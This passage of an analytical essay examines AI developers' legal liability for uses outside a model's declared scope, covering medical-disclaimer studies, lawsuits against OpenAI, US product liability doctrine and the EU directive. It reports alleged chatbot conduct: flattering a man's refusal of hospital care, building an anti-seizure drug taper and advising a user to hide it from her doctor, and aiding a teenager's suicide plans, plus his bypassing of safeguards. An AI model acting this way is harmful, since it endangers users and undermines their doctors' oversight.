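Two studies from 2025 tested whether models keep to a medical limit and whether they still warn people. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter used the US rules that exempt some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Roughly, exempt software supports a health professional who can check its reasoning, and it does not give specific directives in an emergency. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within those limits, then gave them medical scenarios. Both models complied in preventive care scenarios. In time-critical emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were still device-like.

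The result shows that an instruction to stay in scope can fail when a developer would most want to rely on it. It doesn't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers, because some of that output was good advice for a bystander, such as calling an ambulance, and a model that withheld it would be worse. Both models are now old, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to current ones.

In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin) to successive models from several developers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 on the images. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer acknowledged that the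 AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count, so 2025 answers without a disclaimer may still have done that.

A plausible innocent explanation for the decline in disclaimers is that models improved and developers found the boilerplate annoying. But the decline weakens any defense based on warnings, because people read the models' answers rather than the terms. OpenAI's terms became more explicit about medical advice in the same year that disclaimers had almost vanished from models' answers.

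Newer tests have focused more on emergencies than on disclaimers. Tech Justice Law cites a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for 960 answers. The product missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. According to Fierce Healthcare, Ashley Alexander, who runs OpenAI's health products, told reporters in July 2026 that the latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care in more than 99% of cases that need it and avoid recommending it in 99% of cases that don't.

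Newer models may account for much of the difference, but the cases also differed, and OpenAI chose the ones it used. Even with a 99% success rate, if one in a thousand of the 300 million weekly users had a real emergency (a rate assumed for illustration), 3,000 emergencies would be missed each week. Outsiders could settle more of these questions if they had a clear right to test the models. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which, read literally, would include some of the research that a court or regulator needs.

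Anthropic's usage policy treats medical guidance as a high-risk use. A business that offers it to consumers through Claude must have a qualified professional review the output and must disclose that AI is involved. These requirements apply to the business, so a patient who asks Claude about her own pills appears to break no rule. In January 2026 Anthropic, too, began letting US subscribers connect health records, and it promoted Claude's ability to summarize a medical history and explain test results. It said that Claude gives disclaimers in context and refers people to professionals. Anthropic's published usage research sorts conversations mainly by work task, so it is hard to tell how many patients ask Claude about their health.

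On paper, Anthropic's terms fit its product better than OpenAI's fit its own, because they don't forbid patients from using the product for something close to what it offers. They also leave Anthropic more exposed, since it can't answer a patient's complaint by saying the patient broke the terms. Anthropic's statement about disclaimers describes Claude's output, so anyone could check it by repeating Sharma and colleagues' count on the current Claude.

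### The pastor and the tapering schedule

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. By his account, which quotes from his chats, he asked GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, and the answer included advice to consult a health care provider. By February 2025, he says, it was interpreting his prostate test without that advice and offering to draw up a treatment plan. His lawyers plot his use of ChatGPT against such referrals and allege that the referrals disappeared as he came to depend on it.

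In June 2025 Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency staff examined him and thought he was stable. He then spent weeks mostly in a recliner, while ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate blood pressure and heart rate. It allegedly told him that his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13 he nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs).

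According to Tech Justice Law, his doctors attributed the clots to immobility and doubted he had dysautonomia. Hospital records can confirm or refute this. But the doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he may already have had clots before ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in the recliner. That would weaken the claim that the advice caused the clots and strengthen the claim that it delayed their treatment.

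OpenAI can make little use of its October 2025 rule against Winters, because he fell ill three months before it existed. The warning he had was the label "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Asked about the suit, Alexander replied that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions, and repeated that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. She has a point about causes, since Winters had previously dealt with dismissive doctors, had a wife who is a nurse, and made his own decisions. A court could accept all of that and still find that the product contributed.

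The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman living in Seattle who had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. She was losing her job, feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another, and asked ChatGPT for help reducing her dose. Her parents allege that it designed a schedule of about 25 days and later sped it up. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), they also allege that it explained her seizures as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero. She died on February 12, 2026. Her parents sued in a California state court in October, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy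 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarizes their central charge as practicing medicine without a license.

Some of the evidence comes from sources other than the parents. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis used when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and doctors find no other cause. The diagnosis is consistent with the parents' claim but doesn't establish what led to the death. *The New York Times* examined the chat logs and found that Wan had raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it did not. The newspaper's reading of the logs is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it isn't a court finding.

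No court has yet tested whether the taper contributed to her death. The length of the original schedule may not be the parents' strongest argument, because the US label for lamotrigine advises tapering over at least two weeks. The alleged reassurance about seizures and the advice to keep the plan from her doctor look much harder to defend, and they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a product that supports doctors' care. Unlike Winters, Wan died while the October rule was in force, so OpenAI could argue that she was using ChatGPT for a prohibited purpose, but it would then have to explain why ChatGPT helped her with it so many times.

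OpenAI responded differently to a suit over a young man's fatal overdose. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, a spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Withdrawing a bad model protects later users, but tests of the current model can't show what the earlier user received. In such cases, the conversation logs matter more than any benchmark.

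### Legal advice by the same records

OpenAI's rule on licensed advice covers both law and medicine. Other developers use similar language, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users. Developers aim their promotion of legal uses more at professionals than they do in health. In early 2026, for instance, Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude for in-house legal teams and told them to have a lawyer review the results.

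ChatGPT's answers to legal questions, like its answers to medical ones, seem to have changed little. Particle.news reports that journalists who tried it after the October rewrite found that it still drafted legal documents. Yona suggests in *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice* that OpenAI's products may meet such requests with "a figurative nudge and a wink".

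For legal advice, the record of use is the most limited, with no equivalent of OpenAI's weekly count of health questions. A partial substitute is researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, which lists hundreds of court cases involving citations invented by AI, many filed by people without a lawyer. It includes only errors that somebody caught. Still, judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations, while nobody was checking Wan's schedule. The database also won't include a tenant who drops a good claim because a chatbot called it hopeless.

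### Whether access justifies it, and whether disclaimers work

The developers' best argument is that many people who ask a chatbot have no professional to ask instead. If OpenAI blocked every personal medical question, some users would call a doctor, but others would search the web or do nothing. In support, OpenAI reports that seven in ten of Americans' health conversations with its chatbot take place outside clinic hours, and that people in "hospital deserts", more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, send over 580,000 health messages a week.

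These figures are weaker than they look. OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., which is nine hours of the day, so a majority outside them is unsurprising. Its own table shows that hospital deserts account for about 4% of health messages in Wyoming but less than 1% in 37 states. Another OpenAI table, labeled as covering a sample month, adds up to about 555,000 desert messages, which is close to the weekly figure, so one of the two is probably mislabeled. Cost may be the better argument for access, since living near a hospital doesn't make care affordable. But all of this measures demand and is little evidence of whether the answers helped.

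OpenAI also describes the case of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her sight. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT's response included a warning about a possible stroke. Her mother, whose blood pressure turned out to be dangerously high, went to the hospital and recovered most of her vision. OpenAI selected this case, but there is no reason to think it unique.

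Controlled evidence is more mixed. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits and reported in 2025 that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without. Patients in that study dealt with a clinician rather than directly with the model, in line with OpenAI's policy. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios to assess without a clinician. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions for users. Until someone shows that they do, the access argument supports offering general information more strongly than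 offering personal treatment plans.

A disclaimer could in principle keep the benefit and reduce the risk by prompting people to see a doctor when it matters. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their doctor or lawyer. That is reasonable when the product works like a reference book, but less so when, as Winters alleges, it promises to work out the right drug and dose with him.

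Neither lawsuit gives much reason to think that a general disclaimer changes behavior. Winters's congregation urged him to go to the hospital, which is a stronger warning than any label, but he stayed home. Some of the answers Wan received referred her to her doctors, but many others helped her continue. By contrast, Santoso's mother acted on a specific warning about her symptoms. A developer that relies on disclaimers for legal protection ought to know whether they work. Two lawsuits and a company's success story can't settle that, but OpenAI could test it by randomly varying the wording and timing of warnings in risky conversations, then asking users a week later whether they had seen a doctor.

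## Judging whether the use was foreseeable under product liability law

A developer's terms bind only the people who accept them, and someone injured by a product can usually sue its maker without a contract. In the United States, state law governs these claims. Courts in most states hold makers responsible for harm from uses they could reasonably foresee as well as from uses they intended, so a developer is unlikely to avoid liability by showing only that a use was outside its declared scope. It has to show that the use was too unusual to reasonably foresee, that it gave adequate warnings, or that something other than its model caused the harm.

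### Negligence, design defect and failure to warn

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The customer in Nairobi would argue that a careful developer tests Swahili before releasing a model that writes it. Meta would reply that it can't test every language and that it urged deployers to do their own safety testing. A jury would have to weigh the cost of testing Swahili against the likelihood and severity of the harm.

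A design defect is a fault in a product's intended design. In many states, the maker can be liable for one even if it was careful, a rule called strict liability. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often ask whether a safer design was practical. For Llama 4 in Swahili, a safer design might be more safety training in the language, a filter that covers it, or a refusal to answer in it. Atil and colleagues found nearly even results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that a large company can build such a design.

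The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the objection that language models may not suit this kind of analysis, because no programmer wrote the harmful answer. This makes it hard to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but it matters less when comparing two designs, since an expert can run the same thousand requests with and without a filter and count the unsafe answers.

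A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that users wouldn't recognize. California's model jury instructions have a negligence version and a strict liability version of this claim. *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) requires the plaintiff to prove that the company knew or reasonably should have known of the danger. *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California) covers risks that were known or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge when the company sold the product. Under either version, a developer can still be liable for a problem in a language it chose not to test if other people have published the problem.

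### How far foreseeability extends

The best-known statements of American product liability law are the Restatements, summaries by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, made sellers strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products. Under its official comments, the seller is not liable if the injury came from abnormal handling, such as knocking a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap. But a seller with reason to expect danger from a particular use may have to warn about it.

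The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, makes foreseeability part of the definition of a defect. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The test for warnings is similar. Under the comments, sellers need not guard against every conceivable use and abuse.

The two Restatements differ on how far a warning protects a seller. Under a comment in the Second Restatement, a seller may assume that people will read and heed a warning, and a product that is safe when used as directed is not defective. This is probably the best authority a developer could cite for relying on its model card. The Third Restatement rejects that approach. Under it, a maker should remove a risk by design where it reasonably can, even if it has warned about the risk. Section 18 also bars sellers of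 new products from using disclaimers or waivers to defeat valid claims for injury to people, so the "as is" clause in Meta's license would not defeat the Nairobi customer's claim for a physical injury, even if she had agreed to it.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a jury instruction on consumer expectations, covers a product that people "used or misused" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The plaintiff must first produce evidence of such use. The burden then shifts to the defendant to prove that misuse caused the injury.

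Another instruction, CACI 1245, requires the defendant to prove that the product was misused in a way "so highly extraordinary" that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. According to CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a guide from an association of claims professionals, misuse is a complete defense only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages.

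Using Llama 4 in Swahili is clearly not an extraordinary use, because Meta anticipated such uses in the model card. Letting a chatbot control a homemade infusion pump is more likely to qualify, though even that might be foreseeable if someone had posted instructions online. The more widely developers advertise a general-purpose model's abilities, the fewer uses they can call extraordinary. If nearly every use is foreseeable, the test does little to limit liability, and courts have to limit it through the adequacy of warnings, the scope of the duty of care and the cause of the harm.

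### A car faster than its tires

The Fifth Circuit appeals court's 1980 decision in *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* shows what can make a maker liable for a use beyond its product's safe range. The case involved a new Mercury Cougar with a 425-horsepower engine. Ford had designed the car to exceed 100 miles per hour but sold it with Goodyear tires whose maximum safe speed was about 85.

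On June 6, 1976, Shelby Leleux drove his Cougar along a Louisiana back road at 100 to 105 miles per hour. After about six minutes, the tread separated from the left rear tire. The car left the road and hit a concrete culvert, killing Leleux and seriously injuring his passenger, Floyd Dugas. Leleux had been drinking since the previous evening and was well over the legal alcohol limit. Dugas and Leleux's mother sued Ford and Goodyear, and the trial judge held both companies liable. Goodyear dropped its appeal, so the Fifth Circuit decided only Ford's appeal.

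Ford argued that driving at 100 miles per hour was misuse. At the time, Louisiana law made manufacturers liable for products that were unreasonably dangerous in "normal use". The judges agreed that such a speed was not normal in the everyday sense, but held that the legal term included all reasonably foreseeable uses. Ford had targeted young drivers with a powerful car, and its marketing had no doubt exploited that power. The judges added that it would be "blinking reality" to suppose that buyers would never break the speed limit.

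The owner's manual included a warning that continuous driving above 90 miles per hour required high-speed tires, but did not specify whether the car had them. That threshold was also five miles per hour above the tires' limit. Ford argued that the danger was obvious, especially to Leleux, who dabbled in stock car racing. The judges accepted that anyone knows fast driving is dangerous, but found that the specific danger of the tread coming off was not obvious. Ford also argued that a drunk driver would have ignored a better warning, but the judges dismissed this as speculation.

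| What counted against Ford | The Cougar | Llama 4 in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| The product worked beyond its safe range | Over 100 mph on tires designed for about 85 | Fluent answers in a language off the supported list |
| The maker could expect the use | Powerful engine, young buyers | Training on 200 languages, with a rule for using unlisted ones |
| The maker knew of the danger | Ford knew the tires' limit | Researchers had reported weak refusals in many languages since 2023 |
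| The warning was incomplete | The manual omitted whether the tires were suitable | The model card omits what may go wrong in an unlisted language |
| The user couldn't see the danger | The tires looked ordinary | Fluency hides unreliable refusals |

The comparison is weakest on what each company knew. Ford knew the limit of the tires it had chosen, and about 10% of the tires that Goodyear tested at 95 to 100 miles per hour for half an hour had failed. Meta has not published a comparable figure for Swahili and may not have one. A failing tire can also cause a crash directly, while a dangerous answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it. Finally, Ford could have fitted better tires that already existed. Meta couldn't buy ready-made safety training in Swahili, although it could have quickly written a clearer warning.

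The warning might also have a different effect for the Nairobi company than for its customer. Louisiana law did not require makers to warn sophisticated buyers of dangers they should already know about. The company is at least arguably such a buyer, since it builds software on language models and had the model card, but its customer is much more like Leleux.

*Lebouef* is also a weaker precedent than it once was, because in 1988 Louisiana's legislature replaced "normal use" with "reasonably anticipated use", meaning a use the maker should expect of an ordinary person in the circumstances. The full Fifth Circuit applied the new test in *Kampen v. American Isuzu Motors* (1998), in which a man had crawled under a car supported only by its jack, despite clear instructions never to do so. He lost because the majority held that Isuzu did not have to anticipate a use it had expressly warned against.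 Decisions under the statute still allow a plaintiff to show that the maker knew people were ignoring the warning. A developer with a prominent, specific prohibition would cite *Kampen*, and a plaintiff would use the developer's own usage figures to show that it knew people were ignoring the prohibition.

### OpenAI's misuse defense in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and write a note. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

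In its November 2025 answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" had caused or contributed to the harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI accused him of using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by Carrier Management that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

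Of the five labels in OpenAI's answer, only "unforeseeable use" would satisfy CACI 1245. A use can be unauthorized, unintended and improper but still predictable, as speeding is. The other labels could still help OpenAI reduce the damages. The list may not mean much, though, because defendants tend to plead every available defense in their answer for fear of losing the ones they leave out.

The rules themselves count against OpenAI, because a company that requires parental permission expects teenagers to sign up, and one that forbids people to bypass safety measures expects some of them to try. In October 2025, a month before it filed its answer, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate was published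 six months after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. But with so many people having similar conversations each week, it is hard to call his use highly extraordinary.

OpenAI's argument about causation looks stronger. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he told it people ignored his cries for help. If a jury believes that he would have died anyway, the family's case will fail even if his use was foreseeable. The number of referrals doesn't settle the matter, because the family alleges that other answers encouraged him. A jury would need to read the whole conversation, as OpenAI has urged.

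Edelson's reply is also incomplete. If Adam deliberately got around the safety measures, he was not simply using ChatGPT as its designers intended. The family can still argue that the measures were badly designed if a 16-year-old could get around them, but that argument depends on how hard he had to try.

### The coordinated cases, and whether ChatGPT is a product

*Raine* is now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). California courts can coordinate similar lawsuits from different counties by assigning them to one judge, though each remains a separate case. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. The pause also covered challenges to the pleadings, in which a defendant argues that a complaint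 would fail even if every fact in it were true. OpenAI could have used such a challenge to test early whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product.

The proceeding has grown quickly. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits on December 1. These are only some of the claims against OpenAI. Dupré's September count in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026) included 30 new suits over a school shooting in Canada. The health-advice suits by Winters and by Wan's parents raise similar issues. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

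Charbel Habib, one of the newer private plaintiffs, lives in Lebanon. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide. His case suggests that someone harmed abroad, such as the customer in Nairobi, might also try to sue a developer in its home state. A judge could still decide that a foreign court would be a better place for the case.

OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". The label matters because strict product liability applies to products and generally not to services. Judges have disagreed about comparable software. In 2023 a California trial judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the site was more like a service. That year a federal judge in California examined the disputed features of social media platforms one at a time instead of classifying whole platforms. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned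 a boy who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. She later refused to certify an early appeal.

The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that accepting OpenAI's label would decide the coordinated cases. That seems too strong, because ordinary negligence applies to services as well as products, so the families could still argue that OpenAI was careless. They would lose the claims that don't require proof of carelessness, and perhaps some of the misuse rules that come with them.

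In May 2026 the National Law Review listed the product question among the issues the coordinated proceeding would have to resolve. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from December 1, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The misuse defense is even harder to resolve before trial, because foreseeability is usually a question of fact for the jury.

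### Foreseeing a crime

A person who uses a model to hurt someone else presents a different problem. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has sued separately.

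Both sides can be right about what was foreseeable if they mean different things by the word. OpenAI surely foresaw that some users would ask for help with violence, because it forbids such requests and trains its models to refuse them. It may not have known that this man was dangerous. Florida's Supreme Court separated these issues in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992). A company owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a general zone of foreseeable risk, but the plaintiff must also show that the conduct foreseeably caused the specific injury. Expecting violent requests in general might be enough to create a duty to build reasonable safeguards, but not necessarily a duty to identify one gunman among hundreds of millions of users and call the police.

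The widow has also pleaded negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person he knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The claim fits better when a company has noticed that a user is dangerous, so the Canadian lawsuits may have a stronger factual basis for it. *The Wall Street Journal*, cited by Dupré, reported that OpenAI had considered alerting police to a user's violent conversations months before she attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company deactivated her account instead, and she opened another.

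*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* treats "we couldn't have known" as a losing argument for AI companies now. That is probably right when the argument is about a whole class of harm, but a company may still be unable to know what one user intends. OpenAI's chances in Florida may depend on which kind of foresight the judge requires. The parties also disagree about free speech, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's position that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

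### Warnings, shared fault and intervening acts

Warnings to users helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued, and the trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits and OpenAI had stated in its terms and interface that ChatGPT could make mistakes. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence, given OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn about them, and that he had suffered no damage.

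Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the decision shows that a warning to a user can defeat a claim by an outsider. That helps developers, but defamation depends on how the audience understands a statement, and the journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. A product liability court would ask whether the warning made the product reasonably safe. If the journalist had asked about a drug and taken the wrong dose, the same warning might have counted for much less. The decision is also from a trial court and does not bind judges in other states.

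Comparative fault can reduce the damages a developer owes even when the use was foreseeable. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, the jury decides how far the plaintiff's negligence contributed to the harm, and the judge reduces the damages accordingly. If the jury valued a loss at $1 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the user, the award would fall to $600,000. Leleux's mother's award was not reduced, because Louisiana law at the time did not count a driver's carelessness against a strict liability claim. A California jury today would probably assign some fault to a driver going 100 miles per hour. A prohibited use counts against the user more than an unsupported one, since ignoring a clear rule is evidence of carelessness.

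A superseding cause is a later event so independent and unexpected that the original wrongdoer is no longer legally responsible. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. California makes an exception where the defendant's negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse, and some courts make exceptions for defendants with a special duty of care, such as hospitals. Crimes by third parties are often superseding causes too, but under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the chance of that crime is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent.

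This exception could expose a developer to liability if it was careless in training a model not to help with violence and the model then helped. The violence would be the very hazard the training was meant to prevent. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the help made a difference. Her case would be much weaker if the gunman received only facts he could have found in a library than if his plan depended on the model's advice.

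### The EU rules from December 9, 2026

EU Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. A person claiming under the new rules must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble says this includes AI systems, whether people download them or use them through the cloud. OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. It might have more success arguing that a bad answer is information, which the preamble excludes. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A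 reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the mistaken advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software generates the advice, so a claimant could blame the software's design as well as the words, but judges will have to decide how much that difference matters.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its presentation, including labels and instructions, so a declared scope is relevant but not decisive. The directive's preamble counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives lapses of concentration and the behavior of children as examples. It also states that warnings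 cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in Warsaw in 2027, and its model card lists English and German but not Polish. The chatbot answers a patient in fluent Polish and recommends a dangerous dose. The company would struggle to argue that use in Polish was unforeseeable. It would have a stronger defense if it could show that it had made the limitation obvious on the screen or tried to block Polish, but a court could still find that the public was entitled to expect more.

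The company could not rely on its terms either, because the directive forbids contracts that limit or exclude liability to the injured person. Businesses can still agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the loss, subject to the rules on recourse. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data not used for professional purposes, so a tenant who lost money because of bad legal advice would have to claim under another law.

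A court can also help the claimant with evidence by ordering the company to disclose relevant documents and presuming a defect if it refuses. In technically complex cases, if the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link but shows that it is likely, the court can presume it. The company can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could not use this defense for a weakness in Polish that ordinary testing would expose, even if it had never run such tests.

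The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. A third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce what the company owes her, unlike in California, where a jury can also allocate fault to third parties.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer makes or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Publishing a model's weights for free doesn't automatically qualify. The preamble describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute, but Meta's Llama license restricts who may use the models and for what. Alibaba has a better argument for the Qwen models it releases under Apache 2.0, though a court might see the free release as part of its cloud business. A hobbyist who fine-tuned Qwen for Lithuanian and gave the result away would probably be exempt. A company that built the hobbyist's model into a paid app would be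 liable for the model's defects, including any the hobbyist had introduced.

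## What manufacturers owe for off-label medicines and for driver assistance on the wrong roads

Few courts have decided what an AI developer owes for uses outside its declared scope, so lawyers will argue by analogy with older products. American doctors routinely prescribe approved medicines for unapproved purposes, and US law has worked out in some detail what a drug's maker owes when it knows about such uses. Tesla told drivers to use its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, only on certain roads but let them switch it on elsewhere. In 2025 a Miami jury awarded damages against the company for a death on a road outside those limits.

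### Off-label prescribing and the maker's intent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which appear on its label. Off-label use means giving the drug for another disease, to another kind of patient or at another dose. Doctors may do this because the FDA generally doesn't interfere with their professional judgment. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for 160 common drugs were off-label, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. But an off-label drug can be the best treatment available, especially for children and people with rare diseases, whom companies seldom include in trials.

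The maker has much less freedom. Promoting a drug for an unapproved use can be a crime, and GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion settlement with the US government in 2012 was partly over such promotion. That same year, a federal appeals court in New York overturned a salesman's conviction on free speech grounds. The limits on promotion are therefore contested, but companies still take them seriously.

Federal law generally forbids companies to sell a drug or device without approved labeling for all its intended uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2022). A maker that intends an unapproved use therefore breaks the law even if the product is excellent, and much depends on which uses count as intended.

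Two nearly identical regulations define a product's intended use, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. The device version, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the label. The FDA infers this intent from the evidence and doesn't have to accept the maker's own account.

Until 2021, both regulations contained a sentence, quoted by LexBlog, that required a maker to provide suitable labeling if it knew people would use its product for other purposes. Read literally, this let doctors create new duties for a company just by prescribing its drug. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, the FDA first proposed removing the sentence in 2015. Under the amended rules, a firm is not considered to intend an unapproved use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers prescribe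 or use the product that way.

One commenter asked the FDA to delete the word "solely", but the agency refused in its final rule (Federal Register, 2021). Knowledge of off-label use therefore still counts as evidence alongside other facts, which don't have to be promotional. The FDA's examples include a stent (a tube that holds a vessel or duct open) sized specifically for a use other than the one the maker claims. The agency would not treat a maker's extra safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence that the maker intended that use. Without that assurance, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to disclose a danger.

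Under this approach, Meta's knowledge that people write to Llama 4 in Swahili would not by itself make Swahili an intended use. The multilingual training text would be evidence from design, and the launch post would be evidence from promotion. Together with Meta's knowledge, they would make a reasonable case that Swahili was an intended use, although Meta offered the extra languages only for fine-tuning. If Meta published a frank warning about Swahili, nobody could fairly cite the warning as evidence that it had intended the use.

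Developers should be careful about borrowing the protection for mere knowledge, though, because it is narrow. The rule covers only what health care providers do with the product, and the FDA limits it to products that companies can already sell lawfully for at least one medical use. The maker's knowledge of a new use is therefore protected where a regulator has already let the product onto the market and a professional chooses that use.

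### When a maker must warn about a use it doesn't support

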